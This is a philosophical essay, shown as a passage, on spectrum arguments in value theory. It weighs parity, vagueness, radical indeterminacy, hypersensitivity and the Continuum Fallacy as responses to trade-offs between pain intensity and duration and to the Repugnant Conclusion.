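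It helps somewhat that no single ordering is correct. Someone whose threshold is at intensity 4 would choose a million years of Pain 2 over one year of Pain 1, but need not claim that Pain 1 is worse. Value doesn't change sharply at that threshold, so nobody has to explain why it would. Similarly, a legal system needs an age of majority, but eighteen is not the only correct one.

But this deals only with the arbitrariness of the break, not with its size. Nobody thinks that being one day short of eighteen outweighs every other difference between two people. The account also requires *every* complete permissible ordering to have a break somewhere. An ordering without one would rank a long enough series of mosquito bites as at least as bad as two years of torture. If it were permissible, the torture would be at most almost worse than the bites, and View Three would be false. So the account implies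 that a person who always lets extra time outweigh a slight drop in intensity has unfitting preferences, while a person who would accept a million years of Pain 2 to avoid one year of Pain 1 may have fitting ones, which is hard to believe.

Hájek and Rabinowicz can reply that the change doesn't seem slight to someone with a threshold there. If a certain pain stops a person from thinking about anything else and a slightly milder one does not, the small difference in intensity makes a large difference to what life is like. This makes some thresholds understandable. But the orderings in the muzak example seem to differ in where a vague word applies, and a defender of vagueness can read them as precisifications of "better than" instead.

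### How persistent can parity be?

Rabinowicz concedes in his chapter that Parfit can't accept this explanation and keep the Simple View. On that view, every life worth living is good in itself, and extra lives never count for less, so their combined goodness has no upper limit. Applying Thornley's argument about Separability to a single ordering shows the conflict. If extra lives always count the same, an ordering with a threshold must rank one life just above the threshold over any number of lives just below it. The pains in the illustration have the same harsh feature, since on the first ordering even a second at intensity 4 is worse than a million years at intensity 3. Letting extra lives count for less and less would make the change at the threshold less abrupt, as in Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's example with three goods.

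Chang (2022), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks that parity can explain persistence while keeping a weaker version of the Simple View, on which each extra life adds some value. She treats parity as a fourth basic way in which things can compare, besides better, worse and equally good, rather than defining it through preferences as the fitting-attitudes account does. She accepts Handfield and Rabinowicz's argument that the relation must persist, and agrees that persistent incomparability between near neighbours is hard to believe. But things on a par are still comparable, so a gain in quantity can make up for a loss of quality by raising an option from worse to on a par.

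Chang explains why further gains achieve nothing more by dividing values into "neighbourhoods", which are different ways for something to matter. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture and seventy years of slightly milder torture both leave a person unable to lead anything like a normal life. She says the two are on a par, and that adding years makes no difference because the ruin of the person's life "swamps" the extra pain.

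Chang makes the same claim about people living at subsistence level. She holds that a billion of them are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand, although the extra lives add value. This is hard to reconcile with her case against incomparability, where she treats a world as better if it has more people at the same quality of life. If more of the same needn't make things better or worse, View One faces a problem whether or not there is parity.

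Persistence is also hard to reconcile with Chang's earlier "chaining argument" for parity. That argument starts with two comparable things and changes one of them in small steps, assuming that a small change in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable. It allows a big enough improvement to turn parity into betterness, which must not happen in a spectrum. In *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency*, Herlitz (2020) argues that parity can block these arguments only if it "must both admit of persistency and be weakly non-persistent". Roughly, parity has to survive any increase in some cases but not in all. Chang accepts that it must sometimes persist and replies that her principle was never meant to hold universally. That removes the contradiction, but she then needs her account of neighbourhoods to give a reason for thinking that parity persists between neighbours in a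 spectrum.

Andersson and Garcia (2025), in *Persistent Value Relations*, argue that betterness, equality and parity can also persist however much of the lesser value one adds. They explain this by the inherent properties of the things compared, without appealing to infinite value or diminishing returns. If they are right, radical incommensurability is less odd than it seemed in 2018. But a spectrum is an especially hard case for this kind of explanation, because neighbouring pains have almost the same inherent properties apart from how long they last.

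## Can vagueness answer the argument without incommensurability, and is either needed?

Andersson defends a simpler reply, that of any two pains, one is worse or they are equally bad, with no fourth relation such as parity. On this view, "worse" is too vague to settle which of these relations holds between some neighbours in the series. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues in more detail that vagueness can explain what goes wrong in spectrum arguments, though he leaves open whether parity also exists.

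Comparatives can be vague, as well as adjectives like "tall" and "good". Thomas's example is "hairier than". Some hairs may be half detached, so it is unclear whether they count, and there is no exact rule for weighing the number of hairs against how they are spread over the head. "Better than" could be vague for similar reasons, even if "taller than" seems precise.

### Is a spectrum argument a sorites?

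Parfit thought it was a mistake to compare his population argument with the sorites argument about the heap. Each step in his argument supposedly makes things better, whereas each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, so he concluded that "the objections to Sorites Arguments are therefore irrelevant". Stuart Rachels made essentially the same point in 1998.

Temkin has two further objections. One is that the steps in a spectrum argument go in the wrong direction for a sorites. Each grain removed from a heap brings it closer to not being a heap, so it is no surprise that it eventually stops being one. But in a spectrum of pleasures that get weaker and longer, each step seems to lead to something better, and yet the last pleasure is worse than the first.

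Temkin's other objection is a reply to Christopher Knapp, which Andersson discusses in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection he edited with Herlitz. Suppose pains are numbered from 1 to 600, with 600 the most intense, and it is indeterminate whether pains 300 and 301 are very intense or very mild. Knapp infers that it is also indeterminate whether a long period of pain 300 is worse than a shorter period of pain 301. Temkin answers that a comparison can be determinate even when the pains compared are borderline. For example, one year of pain 301 and five years of pain 301 plainly don't differ in quality. It is also determinate that pains 300 and 301 are very similar, and Temkin thinks this is enough for View One to apply to them.

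Andersson thinks Temkin is stubbornly holding to his position here. Two things can be very similar and still differ in a way that matters, just as a pinch of cilantro can ruin a good dinner for some people.

### Thomas's example

Thomas answers with a spectrum argument that is certainly a sorites. It begins with an ecstatic pleasure that lasts a few hours. Each later pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long, and the last is barely noticeable. On his definition, one pleasure *outdoes* another exactly when it includes at least as much ecstatic time and its total intensity, added up over its whole length, is greater. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Since outdoing is transitive, the last should outdo the first, which is absurd because the last is never ecstatic.

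Whether a pleasure can be outdone by one at the next intensity down depends only on where ecstasy stops:

- If both intensities are ecstatic, or neither is, a pleasure at the lower intensity outdoes one at the higher intensity as long as it lasts long enough.
- If only the higher intensity is ecstatic, no pleasure at the lower intensity outdoes one at the higher, because it contains no ecstasy at all.

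So in this example, the claim that extra time can always make up for a small drop in intensity is equivalent to the claim that if one intensity is ecstatic, so is the next. That is the premise of an ordinary sorites for "ecstatic", and whatever is wrong with the sorites is also wrong with the spectrum argument. Yet each step of the spectrum argument still implies a difference between the two options, because nothing is better than itself. Parfit's contrast therefore can't show that vagueness is irrelevant to spectrum arguments in general. The example also counts against Temkin's point about similarity. Neighbouring intensities are all determinately close, but on every precisification of "ecstatic" there is a step at which extra time can't make up for the drop in intensity.

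This leaves open whether "better than" resembles "outdoes", but Thomas's second argument applies to "better than" itself. Call an intensity *i* *super* if, for any pleasure at the top intensity, there is a better pleasure at *i*.

1. Extra time can make up for one small drop, so the first intensity below the top is super.
2. If an intensity is super, so is the next one down, because extra time can make up for another small drop and "better than" is transitive.
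3. So the lowest intensity is super, which means that for any ecstatic pleasure there is a better one that is barely noticeable.

This has the form of a sorites, and each step now makes no difference to whether an intensity is super, as Parfit required. Since the definition of "super" uses only "better than" and logical words, Thomas suspects that "better than" is the vague part. He grants that this inference is not watertight, and an example from Broome shows why. Suppose each coin in a row is heavier than the next, but by too little for any scale to detect. It seems that if one coin is above the average weight, so is the next, although "above the average weight" is precise. An argument can therefore have the form of a sorites without any vagueness, so the "super" argument makes vagueness a reasonable diagnosis but doesn't establish it.

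On the direction of the steps, Thomas says that what matters is the number of precisifications on which each pleasure is better than the first. This number can fall gradually from all to none even if no pleasure is determinately worse than the one before. The three orderings of four pains in the earlier illustration show how this can happen, if we read them as precisifications. Pain 2 is worse than Pain 1 on two of them, Pain 3 is worse than Pain 1 on one, and Pain 4 is worse than Pain 1 on none. Yet each pain after the first is worse than the one before it on two of the three.

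### Why the steps seem right

Vagueness can also explain why people accept each step. In a fine-grained series, few precisifications put the boundary between any two neighbours, so each step is *nearly true*, meaning true on nearly all precisifications. Thomas suggests that people may find it hard to tell near-truth from truth, or that they should be highly confident of what is nearly true. Reasoning from a few near-truths is also safe. Suppose each of a hundred steps fails on a different 1% of the precisifications. A conclusion that depends on three steps is true on at least 97% of them, but one that depends on all hundred may be true on none.

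If two neighbouring pleasures are merely on a par, parity alone doesn't explain why everyone thinks the longer one is better, rather than the shorter one. Thomas recommends adding vagueness to parity here. It can then be true that some neighbours are on a par, and still nearly true at every step that the longer pleasure is better.

But Hájek and Rabinowicz's "almost better" explains the same thing, and the explanation has the same structure. They accept that a defender of vagueness can adopt their model by treating the orderings as precisifications. Where they say that one population is almost better than another, the defender of vagueness says it is almost determinate that the first is better. They don't claim to refute this reading, but they prefer their own, mainly because they accept the fitting-attitudes account. If people may, within limits, give more or less weight to quality as against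 numbers, then opposing preferences will often be permissible, and we should expect incommensurability.

Both readings predict the same judgements about spectra, so people's judgements can't decide between them. Hájek and Rabinowicz's preference is therefore only as well supported as the fitting-attitudes account. Thomas has a reason for preferring the other reading, since nobody disputes that vagueness exists, while many philosophers doubt that parity does.

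### Is the example a case of radical indeterminacy?

Thomas doesn't discuss radical indeterminacy, the kind that no increase in quantity removes, but his definitions imply that "outdoes" involves it. Suppose that two neighbouring intensities are both ecstatic on one precisification, but only the higher is ecstatic on another. Compare any pleasure at the higher intensity with a much longer one at the lower. The longer pleasure outdoes the shorter one on the first precisification, but not on the second, however long it lasts. It is therefore indeterminate whether the longer pleasure outdoes the shorter one, and making it longer still doesn't change this.

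This does not quite fit Handfield and Rabinowicz's definition, because the shorter pleasure isn't better than the longer one on the second precisification either, since it has more ecstasy but less total intensity. But Thomas mentions that the relation can be extended to rank every pair, for example by comparing time spent in ecstasy first and using total intensity only to break ties. The result is exactly radical indeterminacy, with goods in place of harms, because the longer pleasure is then better on the first precisification and the shorter one on the second, no matter how much time one adds.

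If this analysis is right, radical indeterminacy can arise from ordinary vagueness, since "ecstatic" is vague in the same way as "heap". The unusual part is that ecstasy takes absolute priority over everything else. This largely answers the suspicion, which Handfield and Rabinowicz raised without endorsing, that a big enough difference in duration must override any vagueness about a threshold. But the definition of "outdoes" stipulates this priority. A defender of the vagueness view still has to explain why betterness would give such priority to one of two nearly identical pains.

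### Andersson's defence

Andersson replies that everyone who keeps transitivity and View Three has to accept something of this sort. He starts from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's lemma, which implies that if the ranking is complete, some pain in the series is radically inferior (he says "weakly inferior") to its neighbour. He explains this by a difference in kind between the two pains, and adds that the location of this difference in the series may be indeterminate.

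As he points out, radical inferiority between neighbours doesn't by itself contradict a trade-off between particular amounts. One hour of a pain might be better than two hours of a slightly milder one, even if a hundred hours of the more intense pain is worse than any amount of the milder one. To get a contradiction, he assumes proportionality. If ten years of an intense headache is better than twenty years of a slightly milder one, then twenty years of the first is better than forty of the second, and the same holds for every multiple. Some multiple of the more intense pain would then be both better than a certain amount of the milder pain and worse than any amount of it, so View One must be false.

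Andersson admits that proportionality can fail. If extra time matters less and less, at different rates for the two experiences, doubling both durations could reverse their ranking. It can also fail for very short experiences. One second of agony might be preferable to a day of moderate pain, although a hundred seconds of agony need not be preferable to a hundred such days. He thinks the assumption is still plausible for Temkin's series, and that anyone who doubts it there will struggle to defend View One. He may not need the assumption, because View One, as Temkin states it, covers pains of every duration and so already implies that a hundred hours of the more intense pain is better than two hundred hours of the milder one.

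Andersson then considers Handfield and Rabinowicz's two complaints and gives little weight to the one about swamping. He agrees that a break between two nearly identical pains is counterintuitive wherever it falls, but he thinks this shows how hard it is to make sense of spectrum arguments and isn't a reason to reject radical indeterminacy. Every response to these arguments has some counterintuitive result, and he finds this one easier to accept than a failure of transitivity.

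That is a fair defence of the choice, but it hardly conflicts with the 2018 paper, since Andersson accepts the drawback and argues that the benefits outweigh it.

He also prefers vagueness to parity, partly because of Herlitz's result that parity blocks the argument only if it persists in some cases and not in others. *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments* (Andersson 2026) develops the case against parity. It distinguishes two ways of rejecting the view that quantity can make up for a small loss of quality. A conservative rejection, which philosophers associate with parity and incomparability, seems to stay closer to the intuition behind that view than a radical one does. Andersson argues that the radical rejection is nevertheless more plausible, because parity and incomparability don't answer spectrum arguments satisfactorily.

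### Hypersensitivity

Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), accepts that a spectrum argument can be restated as a sorites, but doubts that it deserves the same response. If a pile of sand is a borderline heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same sand, and little depends on which one people use. But whether one population is better than another seems to be a real question with two different possible answers, even if it is indeterminate which is correct. So vagueness about betterness would be more puzzling than vagueness about heaps. Thomas considers a related worry, due to Miriam Schoenfield, that if moral realism is true, moral vagueness must lie in the world and not just in language. He replies that moral vagueness seems commonplace anyway.

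Pummer's other objection concerns what he calls *hypersensitivity*, in which a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. For example, a person might deserve hell instead of heaven because of one more mild obscenity. Rejecting View One leads to something similar. Suppose that no length of a certain pain is worse than two years of a slightly more intense one. A million years of the more intense pain is vastly worse than two years of it, but a million years of the milder pain is not worse than those two years at all, even though the difference in intensity is barely noticeable.

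One might reply that a slight difference in every moment of a million years adds up to a large one. Pummer answers this for populations by changing one life at a time. At each step, one person drops to a slightly lower quality of life and many more people come into existence at that lower level. If enough new people could always make up for one person's drop, then by transitivity enough of them could make up for everyone's. So anyone who denies the second claim must say that, at some step, no number of new people can make up for one person's slight loss.

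Vagueness doesn't help much with this hypersensitivity, because it affects only where the hypersensitivity lies. Pummer imagines a hundred worlds exactly alike in every natural respect, ninety-nine of them very good and one not good at all. That would be absurd, and just as absurd if it were indeterminate which world was the exception. In his earlier paper, Pummer calls an appeal to parity, on which the million years are on a par with the two, "only slightly less implausible".

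The relation "outdoes" is just as sensitive to small differences, but nobody objects, because its definition gives ecstasy priority. Thomas says that critics of the vagueness view need to find a relevant difference between "outdoes" and "better than", and Pummer has found one. This difference doesn't undermine Thomas's account of why people accept each step, but it shows that explaining why people overlook a break does not make the break believable. So Pummer is open to rejecting View Three and accepting that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture. In that case, neither vagueness nor incommensurability would be needed to block the argument.

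### Endless small losses

Broome has a different reason for thinking that neither device is needed. He thinks the best-known population argument is invalid. Parfit assumes that for any population there is a better one with a slightly lower quality of life, and infers that a series of such improvements leads down to lives barely worth living. Broome calls this inference the Continuum Fallacy, because the losses in quality may keep getting smaller and never add up to a fall that large.

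Here is a version for pains, with invented numbers. Suppose a pain's badness is its intensity minus 2/t, where t is its length in years and only the order of the scores matters.

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 9.25 | 4 | 8.75 |
| 9.125 | 8 | 8.875 |

Each pain is milder than the one before, lasts twice as long and is worse. The series can go on forever without the intensity falling to 9. On this ranking, every pain has some slightly milder, longer pain that is worse. Yet a mosquito bite of intensity 1 scores below 1 however long it lasts, so it is never worse than the first pain. The ranking is transitive and complete, with no vagueness or incommensurability.

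This refutes Temkin's 1996 argument, as Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003. It doesn't refute the 2012 version, whose series is finite by assumption. Eighteen steps of half a point lead from intensity 10 to intensity 1. In the ranking above, View One fails at the first step, because four years at intensity 10 scores 9.5 and no length of pain at intensity 9.5 scores that much. Pummer points out more generally that the argument is valid as long as "slight" means the same in both premises.

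Broome accepts that the finite version is valid but thinks its premise gets its appeal from a confusion between two claims. The weaker claim is that for any population there is *some* loss of quality small enough for numbers to make up for, and the stronger is that there is a *fixed* loss that numbers can make up for in any population. The stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker. An arrow in flight always has some distance left to its target, but there is no fixed distance that always remains, or the arrow would never arrive. Broome doubts that intuition can distinguish the two claims. He adds that many people think adding people to the world is neither good nor bad, and so would reject even the weaker claim.

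These points are weaker for pain. Hardly anyone thinks that extra years of agony are neutral, and the people Temkin polled were judging particular trade-offs between the intensity of pain and its duration, so they were less likely to confuse two general claims.

Broome also argues that incommensurability can persist only where the populations better than a given one all stay above some level of quality. If that level is above that of a life barely worth living, the Repugnant Conclusion is false whether or not any populations are incommensurable. He is right that a consistent ranking requires neither incommensurability nor vagueness. His kind of ranking also needs no special threshold, because the level depends on the starting point. In the example, the pains worse than one year at intensity 10 all have intensities above 8, and those worse than four years at intensity 10 all have intensities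 above 9.5. But the same ranking makes a million years at intensity 9.4 less bad than four years at intensity 10. Broome thinks people should feel no discomfort about giving up the finite premise once they see that such rankings are possible. However, the result about the million years is still hard to believe, and whether such rankings are possible was never the main difficulty.
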